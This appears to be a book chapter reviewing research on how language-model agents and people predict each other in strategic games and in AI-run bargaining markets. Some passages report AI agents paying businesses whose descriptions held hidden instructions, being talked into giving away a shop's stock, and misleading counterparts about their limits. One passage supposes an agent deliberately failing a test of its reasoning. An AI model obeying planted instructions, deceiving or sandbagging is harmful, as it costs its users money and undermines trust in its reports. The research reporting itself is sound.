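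Experience does not always bring people closer to equilibrium. In a repeated version of the traveler's dilemma with claims from 80 to 200, the equilibrium is 80. With a penalty of 5, the average claim rose from about 180 in the first round to 196 in the fifth, and stayed above 185 in later rounds. With a penalty of 80, the average ended at 81. In lopsided matching pennies, Goeree and Holt cite experiments in which the row players still chose Top well over half the time after as many as 50 rounds. An agent that gradually shifts its forecast towards equilibrium as its counterparts gain experience would do well in Nagel's game but badly in matching pennies and the low-penalty traveler's dilemma. The agent should instead adjust its forecast in the direction its counterparts' choices are moving.

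## What language models and people assume about each other

Training leaves a language model with assumptions about how people make choices. An agent built on the model relies on these assumptions when its instructions don't cover how its counterparts reason, even if its developer has never examined them. The people it deals with also have assumptions about AI. Researchers usually study both sets of assumptions by varying what a player knows about the opponents and checking whether the player's choices change.

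### Models predicting people

Language models from 2024 predicted people's choices as if people calculated better than they do. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested five of these models on nearly 10,000 problems. In each problem, the model predicted which of two gambles a person would take, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. At least 15 people had already answered each problem.

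When the models wrote out their reasoning first, they mostly predicted that people would take the gamble with the higher expected value. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with that rule, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48, because they depended heavily on other things, such as how risky a gamble was. The correlation would have been 1 if 65% of people had taken the better gamble in every problem, so 0.48 does not mean that people chose well half the time.

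Written reasoning made the models better at working out the gambles but hardly better at predicting people. It raised the correlation between GPT-4 Turbo's predictions and people's choices only from 0.60 to 0.64, while the correlation with the expected-value rule rose from 0.41 to 0.93. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational than its predictions about people, and closer to what people had chosen.

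"Rational" here means choosing the option with the highest average payoff. Someone who prefers a certain $5 to a 50% chance of $11 may dislike risk, which is a preference and not a mistake. The models were therefore partly wrong about what people want. An agent that made the same assumption would underestimate how much a buyer might pay for a warranty, because a warranty usually costs more than it returns on average.

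The models' inferences from other people's choices were much closer to those that people draw. In a second experiment, the models compared 47 choices between groups of sweets and judged how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked one particular sweet. For example, taking that sweet instead of two others is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking of the choices had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking, which had a correlation of 0.98 with a formula that assumes choosers are nearly rational.

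People also read more sense into others' choices than is there, so it is hard for a user to catch an agent making the same mistake. If a seller hastily accepts an offer and the agent reports that the seller must have badly wanted the deal, the user will probably believe it.

More recent models still have trouble predicting people, although the evidence comes from different tasks. Huang and colleagues had models play the guessing game against recorded human guesses. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model with no built-in reasoning stage, tied for first place with Claude Sonnet 4.6, each winning 17% of its sessions. Claude Opus 5 won 16% and GPT-5.6 Sol won 10%. How good these rates are depends on the size of the groups, but with about 1,000 test cases, the seven-point gap between the top models and GPT-5.6 Sol is unlikely to be luck. Stronger reasoning therefore did not reliably help a model predict the crowd.

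The 2026 models also predicted too little variation among people. Across nine tasks, including surveys and games, Claude Opus 5's predictions had only 53% of the spread of people's real answers. Their average, however, was closer to the human average than those of the six other models compared. The other general-purpose models had 54% to 70% of the human spread. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, had 93%, but its averages were less accurate.

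An agent that underestimates how much people vary can make bad decisions even when it gets the average right. Suppose the lowest prices that sellers would accept for a lamp average $50 and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $20. An offer of $70 would satisfy 84% of them, but an agent that expects only 53% of the real spread would estimate 97%. In Beard and Beil's game, player A should take the risk only if player B chooses well at least 96.4% of the time, so an error of that size would make a bad risk look like a good one.

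### Opponents described in words

A developer can try to correct a model's assumptions by describing the counterpart in the prompt. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such descriptions matter. Five models from 2024 replayed the first round of classic guessing games, with a prompt describing the people who had played in the original experiment. Each model answered 50 times in each of 16 set-ups. The table shows average guesses in three of these set-ups, all with 18 players and a target of two-thirds of the average.

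| Opponents in the prompt | Real people's average | Two-thirds of that | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagel's students | 36.7 | 24.5 | 21.2 | 17.8 | 35.7 |
| First-year economics students | 29.3 | 19.5 | 23.7 | 22.8 | 41.8 |
| Audiences at game theory conferences | 19.0 | 12.7 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 37.8 |

Most of the models guessed lower than people had, and Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models tend to assume their competitors are more sophisticated than people do. But a player who predicts the crowd correctly should also guess below its average, so it is better to compare the models' guesses with the third column. By that standard, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet slightly underestimated the economics students and overestimated the game theorists. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, adapted little to either group.

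The prompt also told each model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents, so the guesses mix beliefs about opponents with role-play. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's guesses averaged 6.7 against people with high scores on a test of careful thinking and 41.9 against people with low scores. A guess of 41.9 makes sense only if the others average about 63, which is higher than random guessing would produce. The model began one of its explanations in the low-score condition by saying that it tended to go with its first instinct. It was acting as a careless player, though it could have won by predicting what careless players would guess. Developers who want to know what an agent believes about its counterparts should not tell it that it has the same abilities as they do.

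Describing the opponent differently can also change a model's choice when it should make no difference. In the two-player game, where 0 is always safe, GPT-4o chose 24.1 on average against economics students and 15.4 against people at conferences on economics and the psychology of decisions. None of the five models reliably found the safe choice, and most people miss it too.

### The words "human" and "AI"

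In October 2025, Kim tested the effect of a much shorter description on 28 models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model answered each of three versions of the guessing game 50 times, for 4,200 answers in all. The opponents were humans in the first version, other AI models in the second, and "AI models like you" in the third. The table gives the median guesses of six of the models.

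| Model | Against humans | Against other AI models | Against "AI models like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The typical guesses of 20 against humans and 0 against AI models come from the 21 models that Kim classed as telling their opponents apart. The gap is nearly as large across all 28 models, with medians of 20 against humans and 2 against AI models, so selecting models that showed a gap did little to exaggerate it. Two of the seven models outside the group, including Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, also guessed significantly lower against AI models than against humans. Kim left them out because their guesses rose again when the opponents were described as "like you".

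Kim interprets the pattern as self-awareness, but only in the sense that a model adjusts its reasoning to the type of opponent, and makes no claim about consciousness. But most of the gap is between humans and *other* AI models, and a model can produce that gap by associating AI with flawless calculation. GPT-4o lowered its guess from 23.7 to 5.9 when Alekseenko and colleagues described its opponents as game theorists instead of economics students, so any label that suggests skill may have this effect. Kim's paper also gives two versions of the wording, one of which calls the AI opponents "advanced".

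If the models were reasoning about themselves, describing the opponents as "like you" should have changed their guesses further. This description lowered the median guess in only 8 of the 21 models, partly because 12 others already had a median of 0, the lowest possible guess. The average could still fall in most of those 12, because they occasionally guessed above 0. In 20 of the 21 models, the average was lower when the opponents were "like you". The effect is small, but its consistency suggests it is real.

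It still has a simpler explanation. The phrase suggests that all the players reason the same way. If they do, they will all choose the same number, and 0 is the only number that equals two-thirds of itself. A model can follow this argument without knowing anything about how it actually plays.

A stricter test of self-knowledge is whether a model's guess would do well against copies of itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5's guesses averaged 6.0 against "AI models like you". In a large group of its copies, the winning number would be about 4, so its typical guess of 7.5 would be too high. GPT-5 passes this test because it almost always guesses 0. GPT-4.1 nano also passes, but it typically guesses 0 against everyone, including humans, so it may just be giving the textbook answer.

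Kim also concludes that these models rank themselves above other AI models, and other AI models above humans. In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025), all the models tested also rated their own decision-making as more rational than that of humans. Several, including GPT-4o, were less prone than people to most of the biases in the test. The exceptions included the better-than-average effect, the tendency to overrate oneself, so the self-ratings are weak evidence of how well the models decide.

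For an agent, it matters more whether the guesses are close to the winning number. A guess of 20 is sensible against humans, since the winning number was about 24.5 in Nagel's sessions and 21.5 among the chess players. A guess of 0 against AI models is riskier. If one copy of each of Kim's 28 models played in the same game, and each was told that the others were AI models, Kim's figures suggest that the average guess would be about 8.6 and the winning number about 5.8. A player who guessed 5 would then probably beat one who guessed 0. A few older models raise the average by guessing 22, 33 or 50.

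The winning number also depends on whom the other models assume they are playing. If all 28 assumed they were playing against humans, their numbers would average about 20, and the winning number would be about 13. An agent that learns its counterparts are AI models would therefore also need to know which models they are and whom they assume they are playing.

### Learning from an opponent's moves

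None of these models saw what their opponents did. With feedback, a model can replace its first assumption with evidence, and some models do this better than people. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 411 people who had each played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against one of 15 simple programs. Each model played 20 300-round games against each program. A win was worth 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1.

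Some of the 15 programs followed a fixed rule in 90% of rounds, such as playing whatever beats the opponent's previous move. The others looked for patterns in the opponent's play and countered them. A player could beat any of the programs by working out its pattern.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people against the programs with fixed rules, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. People eventually reached similar win rates. No player did much better than chance against the most complicated of these programs. The three models beat the next two most complicated, while people stayed near chance against them. The fourth model, GPT OSS 120B, won less often as the game went on. Wang and colleagues suspect that it could not make good use of a long record of moves.

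Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to find out what the players were keeping track of. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. In this study, a program scored well if it was short and predicted a player's next move. The best simple program for people counted how often the opponent had played each move, which takes three numbers. The programs for the two Gemini models counted how often each move followed each possible previous move, which takes nine numbers, and the program for GPT-5.1 used 27 numbers.

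Suppose an opponent always cycles from rock to paper to scissors. Counting how often it plays each move doesn't help predict the next one, because it plays each a third of the time. A player who tracks which move follows which can win every round after seeing the cycle a few times. People can also learn to beat such an opponent, because their program also learned from wins and losses which replies had worked after each pair of moves. Learning that way may take longer, which would fit the finding that people caught up late.

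The models kept more detailed records than people did, but they did not reason further. The programs fitted to both groups' play all treat the opponent as someone who is not trying to predict the player, which is level 1 in level-k terms. This is a weakness against an opponent who adapts, and win rates were mostly lower against the opponent programs that adapted. The fitted programs are only hypotheses consistent with the data, and the one for people describes an average player, so an expert might keep track of much more.

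Teo tested smaller models, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and came to nearly the opposite conclusion: a model picks a level of reasoning for each kind of game and then keeps it. His guessing game had only one round, so the evidence that the models do not update comes from his public goods game, which had ten. People's contributions in that game fell by about 0.9 tokens per round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size.

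The largest model could respond to other players when Teo told it what to expect. For each extra token that the others gave on average, it gave about 0.5 to 0.7 tokens more, much like people who cooperate if others do. It also gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end. But when Teo told it which round was the last, it almost always gave its usual amount, whereas people typically give less at the end.

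A model that responds to the other players could still contribute steadily, because each group consisted of four copies of the same model. Suppose each copy gives 5 tokens plus half of what it expects the others to give on average. If all four start at 10, each sees the others give 10 and keeps giving 10. A better test would pair the model with players whose contributions fall and check whether its own fall too. Giving in the final round is stronger evidence against planning ahead, but a model that prefers to cooperate would also keep giving.

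Three differences between the studies could explain why the models in one tracked their opponents and those in the other did not:

- **Model size.** Wang and colleagues' best models are far more capable than Teo's. Teo himself points to a benchmark in which larger models did stop cooperating in the last round.
- **Feedback.** A record of 300 rounds against a program with a pattern contains much more to learn from than ten rounds with three copies of oneself.
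- **The game.** In rock-paper-scissors, predicting the opponent is the only way to win consistently. In the public goods game, a selfish player does best by giving nothing whatever the others do, so a forecast is useful only to a player who wants to match them.

A large model does not necessarily track its counterpart well. GPT OSS 120B has several times as many parameters as Teo's largest model, yet it got worse with experience. Developers therefore cannot assume that an agent will correct a bad first impression of a counterpart over a long encounter.

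### What people assume about AI players

People can be just as wrong about AI. In Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment, the average guess was 29 against two other students and 23 against two chatbots. Half of the students guessed lower against the chatbots, by 18 points on average, while more than a third guessed higher, by about 7 points. The number who chose 0 rose from 3 against students to 11 against chatbots.

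Of those 11, six mentioned the chatbots' ability to reason, and four expected them to cooperate by choosing the same number, so that all three players would share the £3 prize. The remaining one expected the two chatbots to cooperate at least with each other.

Both chatbots chose 50, so nearly all of these expectations were wrong, though harmless. To see why, suppose a student guesses g. The target is then

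2/3 × (50 + 50 + g) / 3 = (200 + 2g) / 9

The student wins if the target is closer to g than to 50, so the target must be below the midpoint, (g + 50)/2. This holds for any g from 0 up to 50. A student who guessed 0 faced a target of 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50, and won. A student who guessed 49 faced a target of 33.1 and also won.

The same belief could have made a student lose in a larger group. If four chatbots all choose 50 and a student guesses 0, the target is 26.7, which is closer to 50 than to 0, so the student loses. A student who guesses 23 wins however many such chatbots there are. The students who were most confident in the chatbots' reasoning therefore had the most to lose from being wrong.

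It is also uncertain how much the students were reacting to the label. They all played against people first, so some may have guessed lower against the chatbots because they had thought about the game longer. In one of the four sessions, the game against people was the very first task. Without that session, the difference between the two averages shrinks from 6 points to 4.1 and is no longer statistically significant. The instructions also described the chatbots as "advanced", which may have suggested they would play well.

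In a more complicated game, people hardly reacted to AI opponents. Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (*Not Yet*, 2026) ran three tournaments of Colonel Blotto. In this game, each player divides 100 campaign trips among nine states, wins a state by sending more trips there than the opponent, and wins the match by winning more states. The first tournament had only human entries, the second added entries from several popular language models, and the third had as many AI entries as human ones. The more than 200 people who entered could submit a different plan to each tournament, but most changed little or nothing.

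No plan in this game is best against everyone, so players had good reason to think about their opponents. The entry that won the first tournament sent 13 to 21 trips to each of five states and 3 to 5 to each of the others. It beats a player who spreads the trips evenly, by five states to four, but loses by six states to three to a player who sends 22 to each of the two states where the entry is strongest and 6 to each of the others. The same entry won the second tournament, in which humans took all the top ten places. The AI entries tended to follow simpler and more stereotyped patterns. Reasoning clearly helped people only at one intermediate depth, and those who reasoned less or more than that had no clear advantage over players with primitive plans.

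The results may differ because people know how to respond to a clever opponent in the guessing game, by choosing a lower number. In Colonel Blotto, people who know their opponent is clever still have no obvious way to divide 100 trips. Dagaev and colleagues suggest that people based their plans mainly on the rules of the game. The incentives were also modest, since the main prize was a popular science book.

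The students who expected cooperation from chatbots were partly right about AI in general. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), which reviews comparisons between models and people, finds that models tend to be fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people, depending on the game. In one study it covers, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of single-round prisoner's dilemmas, while people cooperated in 37%. A person who expects every AI agent to play like a textbook's selfish player would therefore have underestimated how often that model cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma and overestimated how well it reasons in the guessing game.

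### Forecasting games between people and AI

An agent that faces people who know it is an AI needs a forecast of how people act in that situation. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, propose a single model for games among people, among AI agents, and between the two. It changes the assumption in ordinary quantal response equilibrium that players' random choices are independent of each other.

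Some common patterns of behavior can't occur if people choose independently. Suppose two drivers meet repeatedly at a crossing. Half the time the first goes and the second waits, and half the time they do the reverse. Each driver goes half the time, so if their choices were independent, both would go in a quarter of the encounters and crash. A traffic light prevents this by showing green to one driver and red to the other. Game theorists call such a pattern a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying the signal.

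Zhao and colleagues relax this requirement to allow for mistakes. For each action, they set a limit on how much a player could gain on average by disobeying a signal to take it. Many patterns of play can satisfy these limits, so the model predicts the one closest to random. The prediction is a correlated equilibrium when the limits are zero and completely random play when they are very large.

They tested the model on 12 games that Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura had run with people, and on 201,600 decisions by six versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 models in games of the same kind. The model fitted the human data much better than the logit version of quantal response did, and on the whole it also fitted play between AI models better. But the logit version was the better fit for games between humans and AI.

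We can learn little from that last result about how people and AI agents treat each other. In the human–AI games, the two sides' choices were independent by design, as the logit version assumes, so there was no connection between the players for the new model to capture.

The better fit elsewhere is also weaker evidence for the new model than it seems. In a game with two players and two actions each, the model has four limits to adjust, while the frequencies of the four possible outcomes have only three free values because they must add up to 100%. The model can't produce every combination of frequencies, but with that much freedom it should fit well. As Haile and colleagues advise for quantal response, the limits should be estimated from one set of games and tested on how well they predict another. For games between people and AI agents, that test would need choices by people who knew they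 were facing an AI and by AI agents that knew they were facing people.

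## Agents that bargain for users

In most of the experiments so far, the players knew the rules and what each outcome would pay, but an agent that sells a user's bicycle knows only what its own user wants. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how the company, which develops the Claude models, had agents trade its employees' belongings with one another in December 2025.

### Project Deal

Sixty-nine employees in San Francisco took part, each with $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for each person's agent. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in ordinary language on Slack, the company's messaging platform. Once trading began, nobody could intervene or veto a deal.

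Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each agent had an even chance of running on Opus or on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model. Only one copy's deals would count, and the employees taking part did not know which copy it was or how the copies differed. It was an all-Opus market, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then met and exchanged the goods.

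In the mixed markets, people with Opus agents completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. Comparing sales of the same items across the four markets, Anthropic estimates that Opus also earned $2.68 more per item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large for goods with a median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

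People with the weaker model did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. But even if two-thirds of all users preferred the Opus results, a test of only 28 people would probably miss it. Participants were also ranking everything they had bought and sold, so getting an item they liked may have mattered more to them than a few dollars.

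Instructions to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect. Sellers who gave them got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews. Buyers who gave them paid $0.56 more than others, a difference well within chance. But Anthropic's figures for buyers are compatible with anything from a saving of about $3 to an extra cost of about $4.50, so bargaining hard may have helped buyers as much as having the better model did. The evidence on instructions is also weaker than the evidence on models, because participants chose their own instructions, whereas models were assigned at random.

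Instructions did matter in a much larger test. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which people wrote and refined prompts for negotiating agents, then ran more than 180,000 negotiations between those agents. Principles from research on human negotiation were crucial for the agents too. A carefully refined prompt gives an agent much more guidance than a remark in a short interview.

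### Why the stronger model got better prices

Project Deal did not measure what the agents believed about each other, so it cannot show that Opus understood its counterparts better. The gap may have come from opening prices. In one market, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers bid it up to $65. In another, Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35. Of the $30 difference in final price, $20 was already present in the opening prices.

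A simple habit could also produce the average gap. When Opus sold the folding bike, it asked for $75, the buyer offered $55, and they split the difference. If agents always did this, a seller that opened $5.36 higher would earn $2.68 more without any information about its counterpart. Holding out for one more round or making smaller concessions could have a similar effect. Opus may also have picked better opportunities, and Anthropic points out that the estimates could then overstate its effect on prices.

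Researchers could separate these explanations by fixing the opening offers, or by having each agent predict its counterpart's reply before making an offer. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Bargain Skills in LLM-Based Seller Agents* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring what agents believe. Its 3,014 tasks test whether a selling agent keeps track of what the buyer wants throughout the conversation. An agent could do well on these tasks and still misjudge how far ahead the buyer thinks.

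### Uneven matches in simulated markets

Simulations let researchers pair strong and weak agents many times under the same conditions. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over electronics, vehicles and homes. Both sides knew the retail price. The buyer also had a budget, and the seller knew the wholesale cost. The table compares pairings of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, and a weak one, GPT-3.5, on the same 39 negotiations.

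| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from retail | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |

Two other weak models lost less, about 1–2% as buyers and 7–8% as sellers. The last column shows the change in price, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as the weak seller's lost earnings. Profit falls by a larger percentage than price. If an item costs the seller $80 and would have sold for $100, a 14% lower price cuts the profit from $20 to $6.

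Weak sellers lost far more than weak buyers here, whereas in Project Deal the two losses were nearly equal. The known retail price may explain the difference. Even a strong buyer got only 6% off, so a weak buyer who got no discount would have paid only about 6.5% more than a strong one. Sellers could lose much more. Second-hand goods have no official price to limit a weak buyer's loss.

Some of the losses had nothing to do with judging the counterpart. The small model Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its user's budget in nearly 12% of cases. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when its user wanted to spend $500. Others did. Several of the weaker models told the seller their budget when asked and then accepted a price above retail, although even a crude model of the seller's behavior would have predicted that the seller would use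 that number.

Newer models avoid the crudest of these mistakes but still make poor use of what they know about a counterpart. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on small purchases such as rice and soap. In some trials, one side knew both the buyer's highest price and the seller's lowest, while the other knew only its own limit and a range for its counterpart's. The uninformed side got most of the gain from the deal (58–70% when it was the buyer and 62–68% when it was the seller), although in theory the informed side should have.

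Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that the informed side conceded to ambitious offers from the uninformed side. Suppose the seller would accept as little as $1.50 and the buyer would pay as much as $2.50. A seller who knows both limits might open at the even split of $2, while a buyer who doesn't know the seller's limit opens at $1.60. If they settle on the midpoint, the price is $1.80 and the buyer gets 70% of the gain. Knowing a counterpart's limit is useful only to an agent that also predicts how the counterpart will respond to its offers.

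*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticPay, a benchmark of 160 simulated negotiations over shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartments. The agents negotiate price and other terms, such as delivery time or lease length. Before each message, an agent must write a private note with its estimate of the counterpart's price limit, its confidence in that estimate, the tactic it thinks the counterpart is using, and its own plan.

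Without these notes, agents running on the model Qwen3-VL-32B did worse. Their score out of 100 fell from 30.9 to 27.4 with one buyer and one seller, and from 23.2 to 17.5 in markets with more participants. This is some of the most direct evidence that an explicit counterpart model helps a bargaining agent, but it has three weaknesses:

- The notes also contain the agent's own plan, and planning alone may account for the improvement.
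- The score rewards deals that are good for both sides, so a higher score does not mean that a particular user got a better price.
- The notes cover the counterpart's limit and tactic but not how many steps ahead it reasons.

A more elaborate method, which simulates the counterpart's responses to several candidate offers, added only 1.4 points on a subset of 32 tasks.

An agent can't benefit from a good model of its counterparts if it never compares their offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes a simulated market in which buying agents contact businesses for their users. The agents, which ran on 2025 models, accepted the first proposal 60–100% of the time and almost never took the third. A business that deals with such agents gains more from answering quickly than from charging less.

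### Agents that bargain with people

There is much less evidence about agents that bargain with people in real markets. The most relevant study, *AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, is a randomised trial on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. Researchers planned 2,000 contacts between buyers and real sellers to test whether AI help gets buyers a lower price. The trial was due to end in May 2026, but its registry entry lists it as ongoing. It also tests people who bargain with AI's help rather than agents that bargain alone.

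Other reports from the field are anecdotes. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), Wall Street Journal journalists persuaded an agent running a shop in their newsroom to give away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. The agent evidently did not factor in the journalists' motives. Such stories make the news because they are funny, so they are weak evidence of how often agents fail like this.

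Agents do better in controlled comparisons. The post *Piearena language agents negotiating against Yale MBAs* reports that its negotiation agents outperformed trained business students. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people and several leading language models made similar total gains within their own groups, though with different trading strategies. Agents built specially for the game, which updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule, gained the most, although other players often rejected their aggressive proposals. So many rejections may be too risky for an agent that must close a particular deal for its user.

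### Why claims of competence are worth little

All these results suggest that an agent would benefit from knowing which model its counterpart runs on. It usually can't see this, and asking doesn't help much. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, explains why using the economist George Akerlof's 1970 argument about used cars. Mittal studies agents that hire other agents to do tasks. Common standards let an agent publish a list of its skills, but the list doesn't include how often it succeeds.

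Suppose half the available agents get a task right 92% of the time and the other half 55% of the time. A client who cannot tell them apart should expect a success rate of 73.5%. If a phrase such as "expert-level reliability" persuaded clients to expect 92%, the unreliable agents could use it too, for free, and it would soon tell clients nothing. Mittal proves that claims that are free to make can never distinguish the two types. Since reliability costs money and earns no extra trust, developers have no reason to pay for it. In a simulation with these success rates, reliability fell to 55% within a few rounds.

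A claim becomes believable when faking it costs more than it brings in. Let g be what an unreliable agent gains by passing for a reliable one, and c the extra cost of keeping up the pretence. Honest and dishonest agents can be told apart if

c > g

In the simulation, most agents exaggerated when c was below g, and almost none did when c was above g. Mittal chose all the numbers, so the simulation illustrates the argument but doesn't measure any real market. In practice the problem may be worse, because a language model can also misstate its own abilities by mistake.

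In Akerlof's argument, buyers stop paying for quality they can't see, but real agents may not behave this way. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), some buying agents kept going back to sellers even though they would have earned more by staying out of the market.

Agents in Mittal's setting want to be hired, so they always want to look capable, but an agent that bargains may prefer to look naive, stubborn or short of money. It may therefore fail a test of its reasoning on purpose. Such a test can show that a counterpart reasons at least two steps ahead, but not that it reasons no further.

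### The signals that remain, and how to fake them

An agent can learn about a counterpart from its moves, but some moves reveal very little. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) includes a negotiation over a baby product listed at $34.99. One buyer, who could pay up to $25.83, offered $10 and called it final. Another, who could pay up to $38.37, started at $10.45, then went to $18 and $32.50. Their limits were more than $12 apart, but their low offers differed by only 45 cents. The seller held its price and waited, and so found out which buyer could pay more.

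The offer of $32.50 was informative because the buyer would have to pay that amount if the seller accepted, whereas a buyer can call an offer final without consequence. In the rice and soap experiments, an AI judge found that informed agents seldom lied outright, but that their statements about their own limits were typically misleading. Their counterparts were slightly too trusting. Even a binding offer of $32.50 shows only that the buyer would pay at least that much, and the buyer might also have paid $38.

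A record of earlier deals is harder to fake than a single conversation, but it can still mislead. The developer may have switched the agent to another model since those deals, or one owner may run several agents that trade with and praise each other. A counterpart can also invent its record. When Bansal and colleagues let businesses advertise fake awards and reviews, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but GPT-OSS-20B and a small Qwen model sent them more money. Some businesses hid instructions to the buying agent in their descriptions, and the weaker models often sent them every payment.

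An agent can propose a small deal first and see how the counterpart responds. The low stakes protect the agent, but they also mean the counterpart would lose little by faking its response, as in the rock-paper-scissors trap described earlier. If a counterpart can gain $50 on the main deal by giving up $3 on the trial, it has good reason to look naive. By Mittal's condition, the trial would be reliable only if faking cost the counterpart more than $50, so a small trial would not be reliable here.

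Small deals are more informative if the counterpart doesn't know which will lead to something bigger. If only one in 20 does, a counterpart that wants to look naive has to give up $3 twenty times, or $60, for each chance to gain $50. The agent could also ask a question it already knows the answer to, as Mittal suggests for agents that hire others. But a counterpart could send the question to a stronger model and then use a weaker one to bargain.

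**Verified identity.** *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, as a way to check who an agent is and whether it has behaved well. This makes it harder to impersonate a reputable agent, but it doesn't stop an owner from relaunching a disreputable agent under a new name or replacing the model behind a reputable one. An independent tester could certify the model's abilities, but the owner might bribe the tester. Mittal proposes that testers publish tests that anyone can rerun and pay a deposit that they lose if they exaggerate, though this doesn't help if the tester chose easy tests.

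Even an honest certificate may not be enough to produce a deal. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) studies agents that follow the same fairness rule but disagree about what an item is worth to the buyer. Suppose both agents want to split the gain equally on an item that costs the seller $40. The seller's agent thinks the item is worth $100 to the buyer and asks for $70. The buyer's agent thinks it is worth $60 and will pay no more than $50. Certifying that the seller's agent follows the rule would not produce a deal, because the agents would still disagree about the item's value.

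Similarly, an agent with proof that its counterpart runs on Opus would still not know what the counterpart's user wants. In Project Deal, sellers who asked for hard bargaining got about $6 more per item, mostly because they had set higher asking prices. Sellers gained less than half as much, $2.68, from having the stronger model.

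## Training an agent's assumptions about its counterparts

An agent often has to make its first offer before it knows much about its counterpart, so it relies on expectations it formed in training. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, and the training algorithm makes it more likely to repeat those that earned more reward. An action's reward depends on the other players, so any choice of training partners teaches the agent to expect certain behavior from its counterparts. An agent that trains only with flawless partners never learns what to do when one makes a mistake.

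The standard way to train agents for games is self-play, in which an agent plays against copies of itself. In effect, the agent learns to assume that everyone else acts as it does. This assumption is harmless in two-player zero-sum games, where an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent, and self-play programs have beaten human experts at chess, Go and poker. In cooperative games, the same assumption can cause serious failures.

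### Self-play in a shared kitchen

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) explains the difference between competition and cooperation with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent picks a move that earns it 3 points against the best reply and 7 against a bad one. In the cooperative game, the agent picks a move that earns each player 8 points if its partner replies well, but only 1, the lowest score in the game, if the partner replies badly.

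Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Both receive the same reward for each delivery. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained a neural network to imitate the players. They then used this clone as a training partner for one agent. Other agents trained by self-play, or in a population of agents that all learned together.

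The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with a second clone trained on different human games. When playing with 60 real people, the agent that had trained with a clone scored higher than the other two kinds of agent in three of the five kitchens, and about as high as the better of them in the remaining two.

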